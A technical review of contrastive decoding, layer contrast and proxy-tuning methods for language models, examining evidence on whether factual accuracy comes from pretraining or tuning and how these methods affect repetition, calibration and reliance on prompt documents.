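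Missing ability limits reasoning too, as the flat MATH results show. GSM8K may differ in how often the expert can solve a problem that it gets wrong with greedy decoding. The gain from self-consistency over greedy decoding is a rough measure of this. The table compares that gain with the gain from contrast, both for the 65B model. ASDiv and AQuA are also sets of maths word problems.

| Test | Gain from 20-sample vote | Gain from contrast |
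|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +17.0 | +5.8 |
| StrategyQA | +9.8 | +2.0 |
| SVAMP | +8.2 | −1.3 |
| ASDiv | +6.4 | +4.7 |
| AQuA | +4.9 | +3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Contrast helped most on the tasks where voting helped most, and neither helped on CommonsenseQA. SVAMP is a clear exception, so unused ability in the model isn't enough for contrast to help. There was much less to gain on Gekhman and colleagues' recall questions, since using a trained classifier to pick from 1,000 sampled answers added only 2.5 points. On this account, contrast helps when the right continuation is already almost as probable as the model's top choice, which seems to be more common in the middle of a word problem than at the first token of an obscure name.

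## Do facts come from pretraining or from tuning? Evidence from adding and subtracting models

Subtracting a small base model from a large one isolates the effect of extra size, and subtracting a base model from a tuned model of the same size isolates the effect of tuning. Researchers can add the effect of tuning to a larger base model, which combines pretraining at one size with tuning at another. If factual accuracy depends mainly on the size of the base model, the facts probably come from pretraining. If it also depends on the tuning, then tuning changes more than the style of the answers.

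### The formula

Researchers call this logit arithmetic. In its usual form, the score of a token t is

score(t) = L_base(t) + [S_tuned(t) − S_base(t)],

where L and S are the logits of the large and small models. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies the large base model's probability by the ratio of the small tuned model's to the small base model's. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, illustrate it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The answer is Paris, and the year was 1955. The figures and the wrong city in this table are invented.

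| Token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Effect of tuning | Large base × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| 1955 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.065 |

The small tuned model answers with a place, but the wrong one. The large base model gives Paris a much higher probability than Beijing, but its top token is the year, 1955. The combination gives Paris a probability of 73% after rescaling. Contrastive decoding with the two base models would choose 1955 at any strength, because the ratio of the large model's probability to the small model's is 1.3 for 1955 and 1.2 for Paris. The method favors tokens whose probability rises with model size, even when they correctly answer a different question.

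The same sum can be written as S_tuned + (L_base − S_base), which is the small tuned model adjusted by the contrast between the large and small base models. Unlike the extrapolation that Chang and colleagues describe, it approximates a model that often exists, so researchers can check the result against an actual large tuned model.

### Origins in controlling toxicity

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the formula in *DExperts* to control toxicity and sentiment. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert), then added twice the difference between their logits to those of GPT-2 Large. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 13%. A pair built from the smallest GPT-2 worked just as well, which suggested that small models could steer larger ones.

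They also tried the anti-expert alone, which turns the formula into ordinary contrastive decoding with a toxic amateur. The chance of toxicity was 19%, and the text was less fluent. A matched expert helps because both models have learned the general style of online comments, and the subtraction cancels it. Models trained to hallucinate usually had no matched expert, so the subtraction did not cancel their style.

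### Varying the two sizes separately

Mitchell and colleagues call their version emulated fine-tuning. They justify it by treating tuning as the pursuit of a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model:

1. The best model under this trade-off gives an answer y the probability p_tuned(y) = p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Here r is the reward, β is the size of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
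2. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(p_tuned(y) / p_base(y)), apart from a constant. Any tuned model therefore implies a reward, even if its developers never used one.
3. Combining this reward with a base model of another size gives the formula above. Computing Z exactly would mean summing over every possible answer, so the method rescales the probabilities one token at a time.

The rearrangement works for any pair of models, so we need an experiment to test whether the base part holds the knowledge and the reward holds only the behaviour.

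The experiments used three model families, with base models of 7 and 65 billion parameters for Llama 1, 7 and 70 billion for Llama 2, and 7 and 180 billion for Falcon. The large tuned model for Llama 1 had 33 billion parameters because no larger one was available. The models answered 256 everyday requests from Anthropic's dialogue data and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and rated its helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied with it.

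The table gives the results from the 2024 version of the paper. A score of 0 matches the small tuned model, and a score of 1 matches the large tuned one.

| Family and prompts | Factuality, large base + small tuning | Factuality, small base + large tuning | Helpfulness, large base + small tuning | Helpfulness, small base + large tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, dialogue | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
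| Llama 2, dialogue | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Falcon, dialogue | 0.58 | −2.39 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Llama 1, ELI5 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, ELI5 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Falcon, ELI5 | 0.58 | −1.53 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Published average | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

On average, a larger base model gives about two-thirds of the available gain in factuality, and larger-scale tuning gives about three-quarters of the gain in helpfulness. The helpfulness result holds in all six rows, but the factuality result has an exception in Llama 1 on ELI5, where larger-scale tuning reduced errors more than a larger base model did.

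The published average of 0.31 appears to count Falcon's two negative scores as zero; with the actual scores, it is −0.35. The small Falcon model with large-scale tuning made many more errors than the ordinary small tuned model, which fits the view that tuning can't supply missing facts. However, Mitchell and colleagues ran the 180-billion-parameter models at reduced numerical precision in that test, which may have added errors. In the two Llama families, larger-scale tuning alone gave 46% of the gain in factuality, which is too much to dismiss as a change in style.

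Using GPT-4 to count factual errors is a weakness. On 100 ELI5 answers, GPT-4 and human workers agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. Chance agreement would be about 50%, since GPT-4 found errors in about half the answers. Mitchell and colleagues carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them. GPT-4 may well be a better judge than the workers, but it counted errors per answer, so a model could also improve its score by making fewer claims.

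### Proxy-tuning against direct tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested the same formula on standard benchmarks under the name proxy-tuning. They used the difference between Llama 2 7B Chat and its base model to steer the 13B and 70B base models, then compared the results with the real 13B and 70B chat models. These are the *TruthfulQA* scores:

| Model | Multiple choice | True | Informative | True and informative |
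|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Chat | 55.9 | – | – | 81.3 |
| 13B base | 38.6 | 56.9 | 90.7 | 49.1 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 57.4 | 90.5 | 91.4 | 82.0 |
| 13B Chat | 61.6 | 87.3 | 93.0 | 80.4 |
| 70B base | 42.3 | 60.0 | 93.6 | 53.9 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 59.2 | 92.3 | 92.8 | 85.1 |
| 70B Chat | 68.3 | 85.8 | 93.8 | 79.6 |

Tuning affects scores on written answers far more than model size does. The 7B chat model scores higher than the 70B chat model, and 27 points higher than the 70B base model. Tuning can evidently teach a model to resist popular misconceptions even if it lacks the knowledge of a larger model.

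The proxy-tuned 70B model also beat the real chat model by 5.5 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the large model's weights alone may preserve more of its knowledge. But the real chat model leads by nine points on the multiple-choice form of the test, and if direct tuning had erased the relevant facts, the chat model should have done worse on both forms. It seems more likely that the 5.5-point gap comes from a difference in how cautiously the two models phrase their answers.

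Part of the improvement over the base models may come from the prompt. In a system prompt, Liu and colleagues asked the chat models to explain what is wrong with a senseless question and not to share false information when they don't know the answer. The base models didn't get this prompt, so the subtraction measures the combined effect of tuning and the prompt. Giving the base models the same prompt would help separate the two.

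For a more direct test of knowledge, they trained one 7B model on TriviaQA questions and another on GSM8K problems, and used each to steer the larger base models. They compared this with training all of the larger models' weights, and with training only a small set of added weights (LoRA).

| Method | TriviaQA, 13B | TriviaQA, 70B | GSM8K, 13B | GSM8K, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36.8 | 45.2 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
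| Proxy-tuned | 55.9 | 62.7 | 43.9 | 53.9 |
| All weights trained | 59.5 | 63.1 | 51.0 | 67.9 |
| LoRA | 66.0 | 75.3 | 32.4 | 63.0 |

The tuned 7B model alone scored 55.8% on TriviaQA. Proxy-tuning the 13B base model did not improve on that score, but proxy-tuning the 70B base model scored seven points higher, and those points must come from the larger base model. Much of the apparent gain over the 70B base model alone probably comes from answering in the expected format, because the test requires an exact match and the prompt contained no examples. O'Brien and Lewis got 72.2% from the older LLaMA-65B without tuning.

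The LoRA result is better evidence that direct tuning can damage knowledge. Training all the weights of the 70B model gave a TriviaQA score 12 points lower than LoRA did with the same questions. But proxy-tuning, which doesn't change the 70B model, scored no higher than full training. The small model may have lost facts during its own training, and the subtraction would then lower the scores of the right tokens.

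### Which words change

Proxy-tuning changed the 13B base model's top token at 18% of positions in *TruthfulQA* answers and 13.5% in GSM8K answers, mostly near the beginning of the answer. The tokens whose probability rose most on *TruthfulQA* appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". In GSM8K equations, the probability of the chosen tokens rose by an average of 0.131 before the equals sign and 0.056 after it. Liu and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly affects reasoning and style.

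The token list can't rule out an effect on facts, because it includes only tokens that appear at least 100 times in the answers, which excludes most names and dates. The GSM8K comparison has a similar problem, since the result of a sum is often nearly certain already, leaving little room for its probability to increase. In a test full of false premises, the phrase "is a common myth" also changes what an answer asserts, not just its style.

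As the strength of the added difference increased to twice its normal value, the share of true answers kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4 times the normal value and then fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to more frequent refusals, much like those produced by subtracting LLaMA-7B from a larger model.

The difference can also add new facts if the small model has learned them. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on news articles relevant to recent questions, then used it to steer GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021. Accuracy on 3,531 multiple-choice questions rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. Whether tuning mostly changes style therefore depends on the tuning data.

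### Does tuning only change the style?

The idea that pretraining supplies the facts and tuning the style is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment mostly teaches a model which format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that terms such as "knowledge" are too vague to test, and instead measures the length of the shortest program that gets a given level of performance from a model. Tuned versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B needed far shorter programs than the pretrained versions to reach the same strong performance. This suggests that tuning makes existing abilities much easier to use.

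Style can also affect whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) added only the superficial part of alignment to a base model. Most of the changed tokens helped organise the answer, such as an opening "To find", but the resulting step-by-step structure made the model answer correctly more often.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave models pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied hidden states from the true statement into the false one and recorded where this moved the model's verdict towards "true". The resulting maps for Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version were almost identical, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

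Tuning could change a model's facts even if their locations stay the same. When Du and colleagues copied hidden states from the base model into the tuned one, the transfer nearly always worked, but copying from the tuned model into the base model often failed. They conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. The direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones was similar in both models, but the direction associated with refusing harmful requests was not.

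*Represented but misread* (2026) finds that tuning made models worse at judging a text in their prompt, although they retained the information about it. Weights in the early layers were part of the cause. This concerns reading more than recall, but it is evidence against the assumption that tuning affects only the last stages of producing an answer.

### Learning when to answer

A model can also become more accurate by learning which claims to leave out. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this by changing only the tuning data. They split 3,468 training answers into separate claims, asked Qwen3 4B Base five questions about each claim, and removed those it couldn't recall consistently. About 79% of the factual claims remained.

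The tuned models were then asked for biographies of 500 people. The "confidence filter" is an earlier method that keeps the claims the base model gives a high probability.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Confidence filter | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Only claims the model recalls | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The confidence filter hardly changed refusals or supported claims, but these figures imply that it cut unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 6,100, so the model made up less without knowing more. The stricter method cut unsupported claims by nearly 80%, but it also cut supported ones by half. All of these models started from the same pretrained weights, so tuning can greatly change measured factuality without supplying any facts.

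### Damage to stored facts

Tuning can also make a model forget. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested it on other facts it could recall before the training.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
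| Known facts only, all weights | – | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Accuracy on the other known facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points once it began to learn the new facts. Penalizing the model for departing from an earlier version's predictions reduced the drop to about two points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

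One explanation is that training on unknown facts teaches the model to guess. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented facts. Training on facts about entities with realistic names caused more forgetting as the number of facts grew, but training on a million facts about random identifiers caused almost none. Both kinds of facts should encourage guessing equally, so interference between similar names is a better explanation for the forgetting. Guessing could still explain what Becker and colleagues measured, which was false claims about things the model never knew.

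Accuracy fell less with realistic data. Training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%. Training only the attention weights raised it to 86.0% instead. Ordinary instruction tuning can therefore make a model less accurate on facts it knew, but losses of 15 points come from deliberately teaching it thousands of new facts.

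New facts are also slow to learn through tuning unless the model has partly stored them. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match 800 medical terms with their database codes. Accuracy rose from 2.8% to 71.9% over 20 passes through the data. The model took 2.9 passes on average to learn a code it had already produced at least once in 50 random samples, and 11.4 passes to learn the others. In a similar experiment on gene terms, it learned only 5.8% of the codes left out of the training data.

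### What the sum leaves out

The formula assumes that tuning changes each logit by the same amount in a large model as in a small one. Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closes 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models on average, but it closes 97% on open-ended instructions, 65% on multiple-choice *TruthfulQA* and only 53% on GSM8K, where it scores 32.0% and the 70B chat model scores 51.8%. A large model evidently learns things from tuning that a small one doesn't.

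Programming gives a clearer example. A 7B model tuned on code solved 68.9% of a set of Python problems within ten attempts. Adding the difference between the 70B and 7B base models' predictions raised this only to 70.7%, while a 70B model tuned on code reached 89.2%. Most of the benefit of size appeared only when the large model was tuned, so it can't be attributed to pretraining or tuning alone.

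Refusals are a particular problem for factual questions, because a small model should learn to decline questions that a larger one could answer. Suppose the large base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "I", the start of "I don't know", 0.05. Suppose also that tuning the small model lowers its probability for "Paris" from 0.10 to 0.02 and raises "I" from 0.05 to 0.60. The combined scores are then 0.12 for "Paris" and 0.60 for "I", so the large model declines a question it would have answered correctly. Tuning the large model directly could teach it the limits of its own knowledge.

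The assumption is also less likely to hold when the two base models have learned different things. *Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* reports that combining the models can do worse than using either alone when their pretrained knowledge differs significantly. However, *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) extends proxy-tuning to models with different vocabularies, and its steered Llama 3.1 consistently beat both the base model and the small tuned one.

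## Effects on repetition, fluency, diversity, calibration and use of context

Contrastive decoding changes the score of every candidate token, including tokens that have nothing to do with facts. It can therefore affect how repetitive a model's writing is, how confident its predictions look, and whether the model follows a document in its prompt. These effects depend heavily on the choice of amateur.

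### Repetition and fluency

Subtracting a small model should reduce repetition, as Li and colleagues intended, but Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences more often, especially in long chains of reasoning. DoLa's usual set-up therefore includes a repetition penalty of 1.2, which improved its accuracy on StrategyQA and GSM8K but lowered that of ordinary decoding. A solution to a word problem has to reuse names and numbers, so a penalty may hurt accuracy more than it helps when the model isn't stuck in a loop.

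One possible reason for the loops is that an early layer has not yet started to copy from the text. Suppose the final layer gives a new word a probability of 0.50 and a repeated word 0.40. These are invented figures for two amateurs:

| Word | Final layer | Small model | Ratio | Early layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Repeated | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 40 |

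The small model already predicts the repeated word, so subtracting its predictions favours a new one. Subtracting an early layer's predictions instead favours the repeated word, because that layer does not yet predict it strongly. This fits the earlier Nobel Prize example, in which LLaMA-7B's predictions for phrases copied from the question settled only around the middle layers. For reasoning tasks, DoLa subtracts a layer from before that point. However, nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

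Chuang and colleagues also tested whether subtracting an early layer, which is supposed to hold mostly linguistic knowledge, makes the writing ungrammatical. They asked GPT-4 to rate answers to 80 open-ended questions from 1 to 10 for grammar and cohesion only. DoLa raised the average from 6.44 to 6.96 for LLaMA-7B, from 7.06 to 7.98 for 13B and from 6.89 to 7.84 for 33B. At 65B it made almost no difference (8.04 and 8.01).

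These ratings suggest that DoLa doesn't damage grammar, but they are weak evidence that layer contrast improves it. The answers came from random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, so the plausibility limit alone could have improved their grammar by removing unlikely tokens. The repetition penalty could have helped too. The test also used only one judge and only base models.

In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) measured the share of distinct words in each output from tuned models. On German-to-English translation, DoLa lowered this share from 0.784 to 0.716 for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 0.766 to 0.678 for a tuned Llama 3 8B, but barely changed it for Zephyr 7B. A lower share can mean more repetition or just longer outputs, since common words recur in any long text. Contrastive decoding with a small amateur model lowered the share about as much as DoLa on both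 Llama models, so the drop isn't specific to contrasting early layers.

Contrastive decoding with the small amateur harmed output quality much more than DoLa did. For Llama 2 7B Chat, it lowered the BLEU translation score from 17.4 to 12.0 and the share of Python problems solved from 34.8% to 15.9%. DoLa scored 17.3 and 36.6%. The amateur was TinyLlama, a base model, so the subtraction also amplified the effects of chat tuning. The researchers apparently chose the settings for their uncertainty results rather than for quality, so better settings might do less harm.

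### Diversity

Almost any decoding method can make text more varied by allowing less likely tokens, but this usually makes the text less accurate. A fair comparison therefore has to hold either variety or accuracy constant. Chang and colleagues compared methods at equal variety on FactualityPrompts and found that contrastive decoding was more factual than nucleus sampling, though only slightly so for OPT. This also means that contrastive decoding allows somewhat more varied text at the same factual accuracy.

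Most other comparisons measure the quality of the writing and not its accuracy. Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared two methods that are easy to confuse. Contrastive search uses one model and has no amateur. From the few likeliest tokens, it chooses the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) × probability − α × similarity,

where similarity is the cosine similarity between the token's hidden state and the closest hidden state earlier in the text. (This α is a weight, not the plausibility limit.) The method penalises repetition directly, while contrastive decoding does so only if the amateur is more repetitive than the expert.

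The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia prompts. Variety is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct. MAUVE measures how closely the generated texts, as a group, resemble human writing. Predictability is the average log-probability that another model, OPT-2.7B, gives to the text after the prompt.

| Method | Variety (%) | MAUVE (%) | Predictability |
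|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.8 | 4.9 | −0.41 |
| Top-k sampling | 87.5 | 81.0 | −2.37 |
| Nucleus sampling | 92.2 | 86.5 | −3.03 |
| Contrastive decoding | 88.0 | 91.5 | −2.19 |
| Contrastive search | 89.4 | 78.0 | −1.56 |

Contrastive decoding produced text with nearly the same variety as top-k sampling, but the text was slightly more predictable and closer to human writing as measured by MAUVE. Su and Xu treat predictability as a measure of coherence, but it isn't sufficient on its own, because greedy decoding gets the best predictability score by repeating itself.

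In a study by Su and Xu, four human graders preferred contrastive search to contrastive decoding in 65 to 69% of comparisons across news, Wikipedia and stories, and preferred contrastive decoding in 30 to 33%. The graders judged coherence, fluency and informativeness, not truth. Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE is a poor guide to human preferences. In the paper's main example, contrastive decoding keeps returning to what "the drones" and "the Pentagon" might do. The contrastive search text is more varied partly because it adds long quotations from named officials, and nothing in the prompt supports these quotations.

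### Confidence

A system can use a model's probabilities to decide when to decline a question or pass it to a person. Contrastive scores are a poor substitute for those probabilities. In the Washington State example, the expert gives Olympia a probability of 0.40, but after the contrast and a softmax it gets 0.80. The higher figure reflects how much more likely Olympia is under the expert than under the amateur, and doesn't mean that such answers are right 80% of the time.

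The plausibility limit creates false certainty even without the subtraction. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.92 and α is 0.1, no other token passes the limit, so that token's probability becomes 1. An answer made of ten such tokens has a probability of about 0.43 under the expert but 1 under the contrastive method.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested how well such scores separate good outputs from bad ones. Their main tests covered three tuned models and four tasks: trivia questions, news summaries, translation and Python programming. They measured uncertainty by the negative log-probability of the whole output and by the average entropy of the token predictions.

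For each measure, they discarded the most uncertain outputs first and tracked the average quality of the rest. They divided the area under the resulting curve by the area for an ideal ranking, which discards the worst outputs first. A result of 100 would match the ideal ranking, and a negative result means the uncertainty scores are misleading. The table includes three more models from the appendices and shows averages over tasks and quality measures, with greedy decoding on the left of each arrow and DoLa on the right.

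| Model | Whole-output probability | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 24.6 → 23.4 | 18.9 → 14.7 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 30.2 → 34.4 | 29.4 → 18.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 23.6 → 19.7 | 22.4 → 18.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 30.5 → 30.8 | 26.8 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 26.9 → 26.1 | 28.2 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 42.1 → 41.9 | 43.6 → 40.4 |

The Llama 2 7B figures are recalculated from the individual scores, because the printed averages don't match those scores. The two largest models have no summary results.

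DoLa makes entropy a worse guide to output quality on all six models. It has mixed effects on whole-output probability as a guide, so Hashimoto and colleagues' statement that factuality methods frequently do worse applies mainly to entropy. DoLa also makes predictions look more certain. On trivia questions, it lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's average entropy from 0.13 to 0.05, while the quality score rose only from 11.4 to 11.6.

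Ranking SLED's trivia answers by whole-output probability scored −12.7, far worse than the 63.0 for greedy decoding, but this result may be poor evidence about SLED itself. SLED's average negative log-probability was −1,721, which is impossible for real probabilities because the value can't fall below zero. The calculation probably used scores that hadn't been converted back into probabilities.

Contrasting with a small amateur model gave unstable results. It had the best entropy score for Llama 2 7B Chat (30.5), mainly because of translation, but scored −19.1 on whole-output probability for the tuned Llama 3. Some settings were also extreme. The formula weights the expert by 1 − β and the amateur by β, so the β of 0.7 chosen for Llama 2's trivia answers gives the amateur more than twice the expert's weight.

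Contrastive search usually did slightly better than greedy decoding. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute this to less repetition, and note that contrastive search leaves the model's original probabilities unchanged. DoLa could do the same by using the contrastive scores to choose each token and the final layer's probabilities to measure confidence. This requires no extra computation, because the model already computes those probabilities, but the paper doesn't report testing it.

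### Following facts in the prompt

Making a model rely more on what it learned in training could make it ignore new information. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* using MQuAKE, a set of questions that require several facts, some of which the prompt changes. In one example, the prompt states that Stan Lee created the television programme *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German. The question asks for the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. Stan Lee's wife, Joan, is an American citizen in the example, so a model that follows the prompt should answer German.

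The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the changed facts. The prompts also contained solved examples. The 7B chat model was the small amateur for the 13B chat model.

| Model and prompt | No contrast | DoLa | Induce-then-Contrast | Small amateur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Chat, 3 examples | 68.5 | 52.3 | 50.1 | – |
| 7B Chat, 10 examples | 81.3 | 66.5 | 64.9 | – |
| 7B Chat, 10 examples with reasoning | 82.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 | – |
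| 13B Chat, 3 examples | 78.3 | 58.3 | 59.5 | 55.2 |
| 13B Chat, 10 examples with reasoning | 86.3 | 70.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |

Every contrastive method lowered the score in every setting. More examples raised scores, but the contrastive methods still scored lower than the unmodified models. Written reasoning slightly raised the unmodified models' scores but lowered most of the contrastive ones, perhaps because it gave the model more chances to bring in what it had learned. The contrastive methods also did worse with a procedure that splits each question into single steps and checks each for a relevant change. The 7B model then scored 54.5% without contrast, 39.4% with DoLa and 29.8% with Induce-then-Contrast.

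Bi and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the new and old answers after adding the changed facts to the prompt. All the methods lowered the average probability of the new answer and raised that of the old one. This supports their explanation that the methods make models rely more on learned knowledge and less on the prompt.

The cause of this result could depend on the amateur. A smaller chat model can also copy the changed fact from the prompt, so subtracting its scores penalises the answer that both models copy. A late-layer amateur can have the same effect, because predictions of copied words often stop changing by the middle layers. An amateur trained to state falsehoods may favour "German" because it is false, in which case the subtraction penalises the answer as intended.

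The test is limited because its changes are counterfactual, so a method that favours true statements should score worse. The results don't show how often contrast would make a model reject a true update, such as the name of a new president. Bi and colleagues also count some failures to follow the requested format as unfaithful to the prompt. But other errors are clear refusals to accept the premise, as when a model objects that the language of the United States is English.

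The loss doesn't reliably come with a gain in factual accuracy. For the 7B model, Induce-then-Contrast raised both *TruthfulQA* MC1 and *FActScore*, while DoLa lowered both, which matches the earlier results from Zhang and colleagues. The model wrote a biography for 37.5% of people without contrast, 40.7% with DoLa and 36.1% with Induce-then-Contrast. The table shows the results for the 13B model. "Answered" is the share of people for whom it wrote a biography, and "statements" is the average number of statements per biography.

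| Method | *TruthfulQA* MC1 | Answered (%) | Statements | Supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 37.7 | 77.0 | 37.6 | 52.5 |
| DoLa | 37.3 | 55.8 | 46.7 | 59.8 |
| Induce-then-Contrast | 45.6 | 46.9 | 43.4 | 59.5 |
| Small amateur | 28.2 | 74.2 | 39.8 | 53.5 |

DoLa and Induce-then-Contrast each raised the supported share by about seven points, but the model declined many more requests. Multiplying the last three columns gives roughly 1,520 supported statements per 100 requests without contrast, 1,560 with DoLa and 1,210 with Induce-then-Contrast. Unsupported statements fell from about 1,380 to 1,050 with DoLa and 820 with Induce-then-Contrast. By this estimate, DoLa removed unsupported statements without losing supported ones, while Induce-then-Contrast removed more unsupported statements but also a fifth of the supported ones.

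The damage from DoLa doesn't appear on newer models. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in a supporting document with another name and checks whether the model gives the replacement. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 60.6% with ordinary decoding and 60.8% or 61.0% with DoLa, depending on the range of layers. DoLa also left the model's TriviaQA score unchanged. The nearly uniform early readouts that *PruneCD* found in Llama 3.1 would explain both results. But subtracting this 8B model from the 70B one lowered the 70B model's score on NQ-Swap from 76.1% to 68.4%, and on questions with the original document from 71.1% to 65.8%.

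### Subtracting the prediction made without the document

Context-aware decoding pushes a model in the other direction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, use the same model as expert and amateur, but only the expert sees the document. The score of a token is

(1 + β) × logit with the document − β × logit without it.

This favours tokens that the document makes more likely. In the paper's example, the document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that Argentina has won two. The following figures are invented.

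| Answer | With document | Without document | Score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50² / 0.80 = 0.31 |
| Three | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40² / 0.10 = 1.60 |

The subtraction makes "Three" the top answer. If the document doesn't change the prediction, the two terms combine to give the original logits.

Shi and colleagues set β to 1 for tests in which the prompt conflicts with learned knowledge. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, and from 23.8% to 34.0% when the documents contained the original answers. Both comparisons used greedy decoding, so narrower sampling can't explain the gains. FLAN-T5 11B, which was already good at using documents, gained four points on NQ-Swap but lost three on the original questions. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's earlier training on that dataset.

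The summarization tests used β = 0.5, and all eight models scored higher on factual consistency with the article. The summaries were generated with nucleus sampling, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from sharper predictions. In Gema and colleagues' tests, the method also raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's NQ-Swap score from 60.6% to 74.2%. Their own method, which disables attention heads that copy information from the prompt and then subtracts the resulting model's predictions, raised the score less, to 66.1%.

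### Systems that retrieve documents

A system that searches for documents before answering usually wants the model to use a relevant, reliable document and ignore an irrelevant one. Layer contrast and hallucination-based contrast risk overriding the first kind, while context-aware decoding risks trusting the second. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, measured both cases. Helpful passages restated the answer to a question that the model had got wrong. Misleading passages mentioned something similar, such as a nearby date, without giving the answer. These are the percentages of exactly matching answers:

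| Model | Passage | No passage | Ordinary decoding with passage | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Helpful | 3.0 | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Misleading | 60.4 | 36.2 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Helpful | 7.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Misleading | 44.0 | 36.4 | 26.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Helpful | 5.0 | 45.4 | 50.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Misleading | 36.2 | 34.2 | 19.8 |

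Context-aware decoding gained little from the helpful passages and lost 10 to 25 points on the misleading ones, compared with simply including the passage. In one example, a passage mentioning a 1978 announcement changed the model's answer about when the United States normalised relations with China from the correct date, January 1, 1979, to 1978. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers by meaning, ordinary decoding no longer lost accuracy on most of the misleading passages, but context-aware decoding still did worse than ordinary decoding on all three models.

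*CoCoA* (2025) notes that a fixed contrast strength corrects too much when the document and the model agree, and too little when the conflict is subtle. Adaptive methods vary the strength to address this, but *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out that they still always favour the document. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the document is not enough to determine whether the document is right.

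Tao and Agrawal instead choose between the two predictions at each token. Their method uses the prediction made without the passage if it is confident and similar to the one made with the passage. Otherwise it uses the prediction made with the passage, unless that prediction is nearly tied between two tokens, in which case it applies a contrast. This happens at 1 to 2% of tokens.

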